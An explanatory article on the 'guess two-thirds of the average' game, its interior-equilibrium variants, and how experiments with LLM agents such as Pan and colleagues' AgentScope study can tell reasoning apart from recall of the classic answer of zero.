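# Testing whether LLM agents can find a non-zero equilibrium in a number-guessing game

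## The guessing game and how to find its equilibrium

In "Guess two-thirds of the average", all players report a number from 0 to 100 at the same time, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Economists also call it the p-beauty contest and use it to study how far people think through what others will do. In game theory, its only solution is for everybody to report zero. Researchers now also run the game with large language models (LLMs) as the players. Zero is an awkward solution for testing them because the game is famous and their training text contains the answer. A small change to the rule moves the solution to another number, such as 10, which a model cannot get by repeating what it has read about the classic game.

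### The classic game and its solution

The name "beauty contest" comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average preference. *A Historical Note on the Beauty Contest* credits the later number-guessing game to Alain Ledoux, whose role economists had forgotten until he turned up among more than 6,000 chess players who played it online.

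Suppose five players report 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The average is 30, two-thirds of it is 20, and the player who reported 20 wins. The target is the number that players try to be closest to, which is 20 in this example.

No average can be higher than 100, so the target can never be higher than 66.67. Reporting 66.67 therefore weakly dominates reporting any higher number, meaning that it never does worse and sometimes does better. If all players see this, nobody reports more than 66.67, and the target cannot be higher than 44.44. Repeating this reasoning, a procedure called iterated elimination, lowers the limit to 29.63 and then 19.75, and only zero survives every step. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) explains that each step needs a stronger assumption than the last. A rational player stays at or below 66.67, a player who also believes the others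 are rational stays at or below 44.44, and a player who also believes that the others share this belief goes lower still.

Zero is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), which reports the first laboratory experiments with the game, gives a short proof. Suppose that in some equilibrium somebody might report a positive number, and let k be the highest number anybody might report. Two-thirds of the average is then below k, so a player reporting k would have a better chance of winning with a smaller number, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

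The proof works only if players can report any real number. Nagel and colleagues point out that if players can report only whole numbers, everybody reporting 1 is also an equilibrium. With whole numbers and a multiplier of 0.9 instead of two-thirds, everybody reporting the same number is an equilibrium for any number from 0 to 4.

### What people do

People start well above zero. Nagel seated 15 to 18 people at a time in a classroom, too far apart to talk, and had each group play four rounds for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) a round. After every round she wrote all the numbers, their average and the target on the blackboard. For four groups, 67 people in all, the target was two-thirds of the average. In the first round their average was 36.73 and their median 33. Nobody reported 0, and one in ten reported more than 67, which the first step of elimination rules out. The best number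 to report in that round would have been about 25.

Almost half of the reports were close to 33 or 22, and Nagel explained these two clusters with what economists now call level-k reasoning. Level-0 players pick a number without any strategy, and their picks average about 50. A level-1 player expects the others to be level-0 and chooses the number that does best against them, called the best response, which is two-thirds of 50, or 33.33. A level-2 player best-responds to level-1 players with 22.22, a level-3 player reports 14.81, and the series continues towards zero without reaching it. Nagel also tried 100 as the starting point, as elimination would suggest, but it fitted the data worse than 50.

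Over the four rounds, the median fell from 33 to 29, 14 and then 10 in one group, and from 35 to 17, 9 and then 3 in the group whose numbers fell furthest. Yet by the fourth round only one of the 67 players had reported a number below 1. The players did not reason more deeply over time, but started from a lower number. Nagel measured each report against the previous round's average instead of against 50, and the most common report stayed about two steps below that average throughout.

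The most popular guesses in larger contests were again near 33 and 22. Nagel and colleagues compared contests in the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, which had 7,900 entrants in total. The average guesses were 18.91, 25.47 and 22.08, respectively. The equilibrium was also popular this time, perhaps because readers had a week or two to think. None of the entrants' comments described stopping at exactly four steps.

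Level-k reasoning describes the group better than it describes each player. Hahn, Goswami and Mela (2014), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types*, had the same people play with six different multipliers without telling them any results in between. Anyone who reasons in steps, from any starting point, should report higher numbers as the multiplier rises, along a curve of a particular shape, and about a quarter of the players did. A single report of 33 is therefore weak evidence that a player followed the level-1 argument, since that player's other answers may not fit it.

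### Moving the equilibrium away from zero

The classic target is one case of a more general rule:

target = c + p × average

The constant c is a fixed amount, and the slope p is the factor that multiplies the average. The classic game has c = 0 and p = 2/3. In an equilibrium where everybody reports the same number x, the average is x, and x has to equal the target:

x = c + p·x
x − p·x = c
x* = c / (1 − p)

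With p between 0 and 1, there is exactly one such number. If c is 0, that number is 0 for every p in this range, so changing p from two-thirds to one-half or three-quarters doesn't move the equilibrium. An experimenter has to add a constant to move it. If guesses range from 0 to 100, a constant above 0 and below 100 × (1 − p) puts x* strictly inside the range. Economists call this an interior equilibrium, while the classic equilibrium at 0 is a boundary equilibrium.

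Hanaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2019), in *The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games*, used the rule 20 + 2/3 × average, which has its equilibrium at x* = 20 / (1/3) = 60. They credit the first experiment of this kind to Güth, Kocher and Sutter (2002), in *Experimental 'beauty contests' with homogeneous and heterogeneous players*. That study found that people converge on the equilibrium faster and more closely when it is interior.

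The most important case here has c = 5 and p = 1/2, so x* = 5 / (1/2) = 10. In *Very Large-Scale Multi-Agent Simulation in AgentScope*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2024) moved the equilibrium to 10 when they tried the game on language models.

The equation's solution is 10, but because the prize goes to the closest player, 10 is an equilibrium only if no player can gain by moving away from it. Suppose ten players all report 10. The average is 10, the target is 5 + 5 = 10, and all ten share the prize. If one of them switches to 20, the average rises to 11 and the target to 10.5. The other nine are then 0.5 away from the target and the one who switched is 9.5 away, so that player loses their share of the prize. In general, a player among n who moves up by a distance d raises the target by only d/(2n). The others end up d/(2n) from the target and the mover d − d/(2n), which is further whenever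 n is at least 2. Moving down fails in the same way.

There is no other equilibrium in which everybody reports the same number. If everybody reports 30, the target is 20, so a player who switches to 29 wins alone. Likewise, a player can win alone by switching to 5 when everybody else reports 4, since the target is then about 7.

### Reaching 10 without the equation

A player can arrive at 10 through level-k reasoning, without solving x = 5 + x/2, from the same starting point as in the classic game. If the others average 50, the target is 5 + 25 = 30. If they all work that out and report 30, the target is 5 + 15 = 20. Further steps give 15, 12.5, 11.25 and 10.625. The distance to 10 starts at 40 and halves each time because the slope is 1/2, so after k steps the report is 10 + 40/2^k. *Mean-field learning* (Tembine, Tempone and Vilanova, 2012) gives the general result that if the best response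 changes by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of any change in the average, repeating it leads to one fixed point from any start, and the gap shrinks geometrically.

Iterated elimination starts from the whole range instead of from a guess about the average. If all reports lie between 0 and 100, the target lies between 5 + 0 = 5 and 5 + 50 = 55, so numbers outside that range are eliminated. Repeating the step narrows the target to between 7.5 and 32.5, and then to between 8.75 and 21.25. The table compares both procedures with their classic versions.

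| Step | Level-k report, classic game | Range left, classic game | Level-k report, 5 + 1/2 × average | Range left, 5 + 1/2 × average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 to 100 |
| 1 | 33.33 | 0 to 66.67 | 30 | 5 to 55 |
| 2 | 22.22 | 0 to 44.44 | 20 | 7.5 to 32.5 |
| 3 | 14.81 | 0 to 29.63 | 15 | 8.75 to 21.25 |
| 4 | 9.88 | 0 to 19.75 | 12.5 | 9.38 to 15.63 |
| 5 | 6.58 | 0 to 13.17 | 11.25 | 9.69 to 12.81 |
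| 6 | 4.39 | 0 to 8.78 | 10.625 | 9.84 to 11.41 |

In the classic game, the lower end of the range is already the equilibrium, so elimination only removes numbers from above. A player who has learned only that "smart players go low" will look better the lower they guess. With the constant added, elimination removes numbers from both ends. It rules out 0 at the first step, because the target cannot be below 5, so 5 is at least as good a report as 0 whatever the others do. Level-k reasoning from 50 never produces a number below 10 either. A player who reports 0 under this rule has therefore not done any of these calculations correctly.

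A player's own number is part of the average, so the exact best response differs slightly from c plus p times the others' average. If nine others report 50, the tenth player hits the target with 28.95, not 30. The difference shrinks as the group grows, and it disappears at the equilibrium, where the others report 10 and the best response is also 10 for any group size. Nagel saw no sign that her players tried to correct for this difference.

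### Language models as players

An LLM agent is a language model that plays as one player after receiving the rules and any past results in a prompt (the text given to the model). The prompt can be short. Pan and colleagues tell the model that it is playing a multiplayer game, state the range and the winning rule in two sentences, and ask for a number, either immediately or after an instruction to think step by step. A template in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds slots for the game's history and the players' points, and sets the reply format so that a program can extract the number.

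A group of agents is often one model called many times. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), each agent is a separate instance of the same model, and the instances answer differently because the software draws each word partly at random. The people in Nagel's classroom differed in how they reasoned, but a hundred copies of one model can produce a spread of numbers without any such difference.

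The larger difficulty is recall, meaning that an agent gives the known answer to the classic game without working out the rule in the prompt. Pan and colleagues thought it unsurprising that models might have learned the game from their training text. An agent that reports 0 in the classic game may have followed the elimination argument to its end, or it may have repeated an answer from its training text, and the number would be the same either way.

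Researchers have debated the same problem in other games. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) raised it against an experiment in which groups of models settled on shared conventions. It argued that models which recognise a coordination game, and have read that such games converge, will converge for that reason alone. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) rejects this objection for the coordination game but grants that it may be sound for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. In informal trials, most models, when asked, attributed their ultimatum choices to the existing literature. A model's account of its own choices is weak evidence about where they came from, but here it is consistent with the concern.

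Teo describes more specifically what recall might look like. An agent could retrieve a level of reasoning associated with the type of game, or it could compute one from the particular game in front of it. Teo's agents also played a game of repeated payments into a shared pot. They paid in more when the prompt left the number of rounds open than when it fixed the number, as the literature on such games would lead one to expect. But they did not reduce their payments in a last round that the prompt had announced, where a player reasoning backwards from the end would stop paying. The agents were all fairly small open models from the Qwen 2.5 family, so stronger models may well behave differently.

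One remedy is to disguise the game. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) describes experiments with an obfuscated wording of the rules, meant to make models rely less on analyses in their training data. But the right answer is still zero, so a model that recognizes the game can still recite it. Moving the equilibrium makes the recited answer wrong. If the target is 5 + 1/2 × average, a model relying on recall would choose 0, while one reasoning about the rule would move towards 10, so an experimenter can tell the two apart from their numbers alone.

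Finding the equilibrium takes one line of algebra, so the game tests little mathematical skill. Economists have published on interior equilibria for more than twenty years, and a model's training data may well include their work. But a model that can recall the general formula, c/(1 − p), still has to take c = 5 and p = 1/2 from the prompt and substitute them correctly.

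## The AgentScope experiment with an equilibrium of 10

AgentScope is an open-source platform for running many LLM agents at once. In July 2024 Pan and colleagues published an extension that spreads the agents over several machines, and they used the guessing game to demonstrate it. Most of their experiments concern speed or variety among the agents. The run with an equilibrium of 10 is one of several checks, and they cover it in a few paragraphs near the end, much more briefly than the classic game.

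The experiment was mainly about scale. On four machines with eight graphics processors each, a simulation with one million agents took 12 minutes when the agents used a small model and answered directly. When the agents also had to write out their reasoning, it took 85 minutes, because the answers were more than 150 times as long. With a larger model, it took about 10.6 hours.

### Models, prompts and feedback

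Pan and colleagues used six models with freely available weights: Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B from Meta, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B from Alibaba, and MistralAI-8×7B and MistralAI-8×22B from Mistral. The numbers give each model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The Mistral models each contain eight sub-networks and use only some of them for any given word. All six models were available in mid-2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so these agents' errors are poor evidence of what a current model would do.

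In most runs, all the agents were copies of one model and played against each other. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) describes a later test in which the models faced the same groups of competitors as the human players in well-known experiments, which allows a direct comparison with people. The target number in that test was the average multiplied by p, with no constant added.

The temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word, was 1.0. Pan and colleagues tested its effect with 1,000 Qwen2-72B agents in the classic game. Lowering it to 0.05, where the model almost always picks the most likely word, only reduced the standard deviation of the reported numbers from 8.20 to 6.50 and hardly changed their average.

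Each agent called the model twice in every round, first to produce an answer, including any reasoning, and then to extract the reported number from that answer. The second call prevents a badly formatted reply from spoiling a round. But the recorded number is then a model's reading of the agent's text, so anyone repeating the experiment should check a sample of the recorded numbers against the full answers.

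The prompts differ by only a sentence or two. None of the five below mentions how many players there are or who they might be.

| Prompt | Target | What follows the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2/3 × average | "Directly report your number without additional information" |
| Step-by-step | 2/3 × average | "Think step by step and then report your number" |
| Rational players | 2/3 × average | A note that all players are rational, then the step-by-step instruction |
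| Rational players who adapt | 2/3 × average | The same, plus a note that all players will try to guess the others' strategies |
| Equilibrium of 10 | 5 + 1/2 × average | The step-by-step instruction, without notes |

The agents have no contact with each other in the first round, so adding more copies of a model only shows more precisely how its answers vary. The group starts to affect the agents' answers in the second round, when they receive some feedback.

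As feedback before each new round, Pan and colleagues told the agents only the winning number of the previous round, not the average or the other agents' reports. Nagel's students saw all the numbers. An agent can still work out the average from the winning number if it understands the rule. In the classic game, a winning number of 12 means that the average was 12 × 3/2 = 18. Under the rule 5 + 1/2 × average, the agent has to subtract 5 and double the result, so a winning number of 20 means that the average was 30. The agents evidently also had access to their own earlier reports, since their answers in later rounds refer to those reports.

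### First answers in the classic game

With the direct prompt, agents using most of the models reported numbers around 50, the middle of the range. The winning number for Qwen2-72B was 33.70, so its agents averaged about 50.6. Level-0 players would report about the same number, which is well above the 36.73 that Nagel's students averaged in their first round.

The two Mistral models started lower, with averages of 36.63 for the smaller one and 31.69 for the larger. Both are close to 33.33, the level-1 report. This may be partly because these models reasoned even though the prompt told them to answer directly, without reasoning. Pan and colleagues print one sample answer per model, which is very little evidence, but only the two Mistral answers contain an explanation. MistralAI-8×22B assumed an average of 50, took two-thirds of it and reported 34. The other four answers are bare numbers, including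 a 75 from Qwen2-7B, a number that the first step of elimination rules out.

The step-by-step prompt lowered the winning number for Qwen2-72B from 33.70 to 12.76, which means that the average fell from about 50.6 to 19.1. The new average lies between the level-2 and level-3 reports and almost matches the average guess of *Financial Times* readers. A researcher who had tried only the direct prompt would have concluded that this model cannot take even one step of reasoning in the game.

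More than 30% of the MistralAI-8×22B agents given the step-by-step prompt reported a number around 0. Pan and colleagues treat this as reaching the Nash equilibrium, but agents reciting the answer from memory would report the same numbers. In the first round of a game that combined three models, with 500 agents each, the MistralAI-8×22B agents again consistently reported 0, the Llama3-70B agents reported numbers around 33, and most Qwen2-72B agents reported numbers between 0 and 50. The Qwen2-72B agents did best in that round, so choosing the equilibrium immediately was not the best strategy against opponents who didn't.

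Descriptions of the players also changed the agents' first answers, even though the rule stayed the same. Agents generally reported numbers closer to 0 when the prompt described the other players as rational. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues gave the agents invented biographies, with 200 agents in each group. Agents described as more educated, or as economists or professors of game theory, tended to report lower numbers. The largest gap between two levels of education was 8.24 for Qwen2-72B, 5.72 for Llama3-70B and 3.49 for MistralAI-8×22B. A model's first answer therefore depends partly on what the prompt suggests about the players, and not only on how far the model can reason.

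Over several rounds of the classic game, the numbers the agents reported fell towards 0, and they fell faster with the step-by-step prompt than with the direct one. Pan and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents understood the game well.

### The run with the new rule

To check how much the models' prior knowledge of the game mattered, Pan and colleagues first replaced the two-thirds with 1/2 and with 51/100, which leaves the equilibrium at 0. They then moved the equilibrium to 10 by making the winner the player "closest to 5 plus 1/2 of the average of all reported numbers". They expected that agents with a limited understanding of the game or poor reasoning ability might not behave sensibly under this rule.

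The constant in the published prompt is 5. This is consistent with the equilibrium of 10 that Pan and colleagues state, and with their agents' calculations, which start with 5 + 1/2 × 50 = 30. One text copy of the paper has a copying error that gives the rule as "5/2 plus 1/2 of the average". That rule would put the equilibrium at (5/2) / (1/2) = 5.

Pan and colleagues discuss the results for two models, Qwen2-72B and MistralAI-8×22B. Some agents using these models worked out the equilibrium in the first round, and the reported numbers gradually approached 10 over the following rounds. The MistralAI-8×22B results are useful because so many of its agents had reported 0 in the classic game. If those agents had only been repeating a memorised answer, many should have reported 0 again.

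Pan and colleagues give no success rate, so "some agents" could mean one in twenty or more than half. They plot the distribution of reported numbers, but neither the caption nor the discussion gives the share of agents who reported 10 in the first round, the average in any round, the number of agents or the number of rounds. Their other experiments on agents' behaviour used groups of 200 to 1,000 or more, and they followed the classic game for at least five rounds, so this run may have been of a similar size.

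In the classic game, Qwen2-72B's average with the step-by-step prompt was between the level-2 and level-3 reports. Under the new rule, the same depth of reasoning leads to a number between 20 and 15, which gives a rough idea of what to expect from the model. An agent that reported 10 in the first round therefore went further, either by solving x = 5 + x/2 or by following the steps until it could tell which number they were approaching. The agent that Pan and colleagues quote as an example of success took the second route. It calculated six steps, down to 10.625, and then settled on 10 as an educated guess.

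Reporting 10 is also not necessarily the best play in the first round. If the other agents in a large group average 30, the target is about 20, and an agent that reports 20 beats one that reports 10. First answers could range from 10 to 30 even if every agent understood the rule, because the agents might expect different answers from each other. Even an exact count of the agents that reported 10 would therefore not measure how many understood the game.

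Pan and colleagues report that some agents made arithmetic errors, especially with decimals, and that others reasoned correctly for several steps and then reported 0. They call such mistakes infrequent and judge that they do not affect the results for the group, but they give no count. The number of agents that reported 0 would be useful to know, because 0 is the report that would reveal recall under this rule. If 2% of the agents reported 0, recall would be a minor problem in these models, whereas 30% would mean that the new rule had hardly changed the behaviour of MistralAI-8×22B.

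All the agents in this run had the step-by-step prompt, so the run cannot show whether they would have moved away from 50 without it. The new rule differs from the classic one in both the constant and the slope, so the earlier run with 1/2 × average is a better comparison than the classic game. Pan and colleagues do not discuss how the two Llama models or the two smaller models from Alibaba and Mistral did under the new rule.

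### From convergence to understanding

Pan and colleagues concluded that the agents understood the game and could make reasonable decisions. They went on to credit the agents with powerful reasoning abilities and great potential for use in simulations. They make the case in a few sentences, which come to the following argument:

1. The models may have learned the classic game from their training text, so reports of 0 in that game do not establish that they understand it.
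2. Under the rule 5 + 1/2 × average, the equilibrium is 10. An agent that understands the game poorly, or reasons poorly, might not behave sensibly under this rule.
3. Some agents using Qwen2-72B and MistralAI-8×22B worked out the equilibrium in the first round.
4. Over the following rounds, the numbers reported by agents using these models gradually approached 10.
5. The written answers of individual agents include correct calculations of the equilibrium, and mistakes are infrequent.
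6. Therefore, the agents understand the game and can make reasonable decisions in it.

The first-round result in step 3 is the most direct evidence, since the agents had received no feedback and could use only the prompt and their training. But the result covers only "some" agents, while the conclusion is about the agents in general. An agent that reported 10 at the start was already at the equilibrium, so the gradual movement toward 10 in step 4 must come largely from the agents that had not found it.

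From the second round onwards, each winning number helped those other agents by giving them a new starting point. Their movement towards 10 supports the conclusion only if agents that did not understand the rule would have behaved differently after seeing the same winning numbers. Pan and colleagues do not compare the agents with a simple procedure that reacts to the winning number without reasoning about the equilibrium.

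The written answers in step 5 could fill part of this gap, since they show how individual agents arrived at their numbers. Pan and colleagues print one correct calculation for the new rule and one answer that arrives at 0. These show that both kinds occurred, but not how common either was.

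## Choosing a rule that makes the test informative

An agent that reports 10 under the rule 5 + 1/2 × average may have solved the equation, or it may have taken a few steps of reasoning and picked the nearest round number. A designer can make such coincidences less common by choosing where the equilibrium lies, how strongly and in which direction the target follows the average, whether players may report decimals, how the game rewards players, whether a player's own number counts in the average, and how many players there are. Economists have tried most of these options on people. They found that certain rules bring a group close to the equilibrium even though its members reason no further than usual, so getting close is not proof of deeper reasoning.

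### Where the equilibrium lies

A report at the equilibrium is good evidence of understanding only if players who don't understand the game rarely report that number. Such players often report zero, the answer to the classic game, or 50, which is the middle of the range and the usual direct answer of the agents that Pan and colleagues tested. They may also report the constant because it appears in the rule. Hanaki and colleagues suggest that 20 may stand out under the rule 20 + 2/3 × average, and 100 under the rule 100 − 2/3 × average. The equilibrium should also be far from the early level-k reports, or an agent that has taken only one or two steps of reasoning will look as if it had solved the game.

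After k steps of reasoning from 50, a level-k player's guess is |50 − x*| × |p|^k away from the equilibrium x*, where |p| is the absolute value of the slope. Moving the equilibrium farther from 50 therefore also moves it farther from the guesses at the early steps. If the equilibrium is exactly 50, a player who guesses 50 without any reasoning is already there.

This was the case in the experiment where Güth and colleagues found an advantage for interior equilibria. Sutan and Willinger (2005) point out in *Why do we guess better in negative feedback situations?* that the interior equilibrium in that experiment was 50, a number that stands out anyway. Players picking at random from 0 to 100 would also have averaged about 50 in the first round. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the particular number rather than from the equilibrium being inside the range.

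An equilibrium of 10 works better. It is 40 away from the middle of the range, and the first two steps from 50 lead to 30 and 20, which are easy to distinguish from 10. But an agent could still answer 10 without solving for the equilibrium. An agent that has worked its way down to 12.5 or 11.25 may settle on 10 because it is a round number. Doubling the 5 in the prompt also gives 10, as does dividing the constant by the slope instead of by 1 minus the slope, since both are 1/2 here.

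These shortcuts fail under the rule 6.3 + 0.55 × average. The equilibrium is 6.3/0.45 = 14, while doubling the constant gives 12.6 and dividing it by the slope gives 11.45. Applying the rule repeatedly from 50 gives 33.8, 24.9, 20.0, 17.3, 15.8 and 15.0, so an agent that stops after six steps and rounds its answer reports 15 instead of 14.

This rule has drawbacks too. The third step in the classic game is 14.81, which is within 1 of 14, so a researcher has to record decimals and score answers strictly. Decimals also make the arithmetic harder, and more of Pan and colleagues' agents reported numbers around 50 when the slope was 51/100 than when it was 1/2. An agent that finds 10 under the simpler rule but misses 14 under this one may have relied on a shortcut, or it may just be bad at decimals. Its written calculation should usually show which explanation is right.

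The equilibrium can also be high. Under the rule 35.1 + 0.55 × average, it is 35.1/0.45 = 78, and the steps from 50 rise to 62.6, 69.5 and then 73.3. An agent that has only learned that good players of this game choose low numbers will move in the wrong direction. If the equilibrium were 10 or 14, the same agent could land near the right answer by luck.

### How steep the slope should be

With a small slope, almost any reasoning leads close to the equilibrium. The rule 10.5 + 1/4 × average also has its equilibrium at 14, but applying it repeatedly from 50 gives 23, 16.25 and 14.56. After three steps, an agent's report hardly differs from that of an agent that solved the equation.

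A slope close to 1 has the opposite effect. Under the rule 1.4 + 0.9 × average, the equilibrium is again 14, but the first three steps are only 46.4, 43.2 and 40.2. An agent that reports 14 in the first round almost certainly did not get there in three or four steps. However, the rule is a poor choice for repeated rounds, because a group that moved one step per round would need 35 rounds to come within 1 of the equilibrium, compared with six for a slope of 0.55. Small mistakes also matter more. Misreading 0.9 as 0.91 gives an equilibrium of 15.6, whereas misreading 0.55 as 0.56 moves it only from 14 to 14.3.

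Slopes between about 0.5 and 0.7 are a reasonable compromise for an experiment meant to yield useful data from both the first round and several later ones. If the budget allows two experiments, a steep rule suits one with a single round and no feedback.

### What a negative slope does

The target can also fall as the average rises, which economists call negative feedback. Farming is a common example. If all farmers expect a high price, they plant more, and the large harvest brings the price down. In the guessing game, the rule 100 − 2/3 × average has a slope of −2/3. Its equilibrium is still c/(1 − p), or 100/(5/3) = 60, the same as under the rule 20 + 2/3 × average.

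The two rules lead to 60 along different paths. Suppose everybody reports x* + d, which is a distance d from the equilibrium. The target is then

c + p(x* + d) = (c + p·x*) + p·d = x* + p·d

because c + p·x* equals x* at the equilibrium. Each step multiplies the distance by p. If p is positive, the distance shrinks but keeps its sign, so the steps approach from one side. If p is negative, the sign changes at every step and the numbers land alternately above and below the equilibrium. Starting from 50, which is 10 below 60, the steps are:

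| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 2/3 × average | 53.3 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| 100 − 2/3 × average | 66.7 | 55.6 | 63.0 |

After the same number of steps, a player is equally far from 60 under both rules. But in experiments with people, groups got much closer to 60 when the slope was negative.

Sutan and Willinger had 128 students play ten rounds in 16 groups of eight, with a prize of 8 euros per round. Nine groups played with the target 100 − 2/3 × average, which has its equilibrium at 60, and seven with 100 − 1/4 × average, which has its equilibrium at 80. First-round guesses averaged 56.46 and 78.04, close to the equilibria. The winning numbers then swung above and below the equilibrium, as the derivation predicts. From the fifth round on, more than 82% of the numbers in the first version were between 58.7 and 61.1. Another four groups played with 2/3 × (average +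 30), which is the same as 20 + 2/3 × average. Their guesses moved towards 60 but were still below it in the tenth round.

Sutan and Willinger (2009), in *Guessing with negative feedback*, again found that people chose numbers closer to the equilibrium when the slope was negative. But the estimated number of reasoning steps was no different from that for a positive slope, so the rule, rather than deeper reasoning, explains the closer choices.

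The largest of these experiments, by Hanaki and colleagues, involved 1,432 students at a French business school. Each student played once under each rule and didn't learn the result of the first game before playing the second. Group size varied, and one set of students knew only that their group could be anything from two people to everyone in the room. The table gives the average distance from 60 in each student's first game.

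| Group size | 20 + 2/3 × average | 100 − 2/3 × average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.17 | 21.87 |
| 3 | 24.51 | 23.38 |
| 4 | 25.58 | 24.72 |
| 5 | 28.33 | 18.40 |
| 6 | 25.29 | 9.77 |
| 8 | 23.41 | 9.16 |
| 16 | 25.29 | 12.55 |
| Unknown | 21.04 | 15.52 |

In groups of two to four, the difference between the rules was not statistically significant. From five players upwards it was, and comparing each student's two answers led to the same conclusion. (The published figures for the positive slope are identical for groups of 6 and 16, down to the standard deviation, so one of them may be a copying error.)

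A player who picked a whole number from 0 to 100 at random would be about 26 away from 60 on average, so the students did little or no better than chance under the positive slope. Under the negative slope, the best groups were about 9 away, but a player who reported 50 every time without reading the rule would have been 10 away. The students didn't do that, since their numbers clustered around 60, but the average distance alone could not have shown it because an equilibrium of 60 is too close to the middle of the range.

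Hanaki and colleagues explain the difference between the rules by how thoughtful players respond to less thoughtful ones. Consider a player in a large group who expects half of the others to report 50 and half to be one step ahead. Under the positive slope, the others report 50 and 53.3, which average 51.7, so the best response is 54.4. Under the negative slope, they report 50 and 66.7, which lie on opposite sides of the equilibrium of 60 and average 58.3, so the best response is 61.1. The same amount of reasoning leaves the player 5.6 away from the equilibrium under the positive slope and 1.1 away under the negative slope.

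Sutan and Willinger argued instead in 2005 that a negative slope makes the equilibrium easier to locate because iterated elimination removes numbers alternately from the bottom and the top of the range. But elimination also works from both ends when a rule combines a positive slope with a constant. Under 20 + 2/3 × average, the range shrinks to 20–86.7 and then to 33.3–77.8. Under 100 − 2/3 × average, it shrinks to 33.3–100 and then to 33.3–77.8. Both rules leave the same range after two steps, so elimination is unlikely to account for the large gap that Hanaki and colleagues measured between them.

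Language models behaved similarly in a simulated market. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, had groups of six GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents forecast a price for 50 rounds. Apart from small random noise, the price was 20/21 × (average forecast + 3) in one market (positive slope) and 20/21 × (123 − average forecast) in the other (negative slope), so the equilibrium was 60 in both. With the negative slope, the GPT-4 agents reached 60 in 10 to 15 rounds, almost as fast as people. With the positive slope, they settled slightly above it. The GPT-3.5 agents took about 25 rounds with the negative slope and did not settle with the positive one. In these runs, the agents could read their own reasoning from the previous three rounds. When GPT-4 agents could read only the last round's reasoning, they did not converge in either market.

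Both models date from 2023, so their speed is mostly of historical interest. More usefully, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the swings in the negative market to agents expecting the price to stay near its previous value. The agents reached 60 even though they probably could not have calculated it from the prompt. Their instructions stayed close to those given to the people in the original experiment, who did not know the exact equation.

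Settling near the equilibrium is therefore weaker evidence that a group understands the game under a negative slope than under a positive one. A negative slope also makes shallow reasoning harder to distinguish from deep reasoning. If the target can never leave the range from 0 to 100, a player who takes a single step from 50 under a negative slope is at most 8.6 away from the equilibrium, whatever the constant. Under 5 + 1/2 × average, the same player is 20 away. The negative slope is more useful for checking whether individual agents have read the rule. An agent that expects the others to average 50 should report 66.7, while one that has overlooked the minus sign or applied the routine of the classic game will report a number below 50 instead of above it.

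Steeper negative slopes are also possible. In *Planar Beauty Contests*, Anufriev, Duffy and Panchenko (2019) had groups of ten people guess two numbers in each of 15 rounds, with one target depending on the averages of both. The four versions of the game had different slopes but the same equilibrium, 90 for one number and 20 for the other. People found the equilibrium when both slopes were between −1 and 1. They also found it when one slope was below −1, although level-k reasoning predicts that a group whose members all reason to the same depth will move away from it. When a slope was above 1, they ended up at the edge of the range.

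A version with one number would be 150 − 3/2 × average, with its equilibrium at 60. The steps from 50 are 75, 37.5 and 93.75, each further from 60 than the one before. Agents that kept taking one step per round would never settle. Agents that did settle would have to be using another method, though not necessarily algebra. Anufriev and colleagues could explain their groups' success with a model in which people gradually adjust their guesses in response to past results.

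### Real numbers or integers

Pan and colleagues let their agents report any real number from 0 to 100. Hanaki and colleagues allowed only whole numbers because they wanted to compare the students' choices with a model that calculates a probability for each possible number. Few people in an earlier experiment had used decimals anyway.

Restricting players to whole numbers can create extra equilibria, as it does in the classic game. *The Keynesian beauty contest revisited* describes an extreme case in which every whole number that players could choose was an equilibrium. The rule 6.3 + 0.55 × average also has extra equilibria. Suppose 20 players all report 15, so the target is 14.55. With real numbers, a player could win alone by reporting 14.9. With whole numbers, the best alternative is 14, which lowers the target to 14.52. The player who switched is then 0.52 away and the others only 0.48,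 so switching loses. Everybody reporting 15 is therefore an equilibrium, and so is everybody reporting 13. Both equilibria exist in any group of 11 or more players.

The rule 5 + 1/2 × average doesn't have this problem. If everybody reports 11, the target is 10.5. A player who switches to 10 lowers the target slightly, so 10 is closer to it than 11 and wins. A designer who wants whole numbers should therefore keep the slope at 1/2 or below.

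Real-number answers also make it easier to infer the calculation behind them. Under the rule 6.3 + 0.55 × average, a report of 24.89 almost certainly comes from two steps of reasoning that started at 50, whereas a report of 25 could have been reached in many ways.

### A prize for the closest or payment by distance

Most experiments since Nagel's have used her rule of awarding a prize to the closest player. The alternative is to pay every player according to their distance from the target. Anufriev and colleagues, for example, paid 500/(5 + total error) points in each round, so a perfect guess earned 100 points and a total error of 5 earned 50.

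With a prize for the closest guess, only rank matters, so a player who is 2 away from the target can lose and a player who is 30 away can win, depending on the other guesses. When payment depends on distance from the target, a player's best guess is roughly the number they expect the target to be, so a researcher can read the guess as a forecast.

Payment by distance also has a drawback. All players can earn the maximum together by reporting the equilibrium, so an agent that wants a good result for the group has a reason to choose it even if it isn't trying to beat the others. A prize has a fixed total, so the group cannot gain by coordinating.

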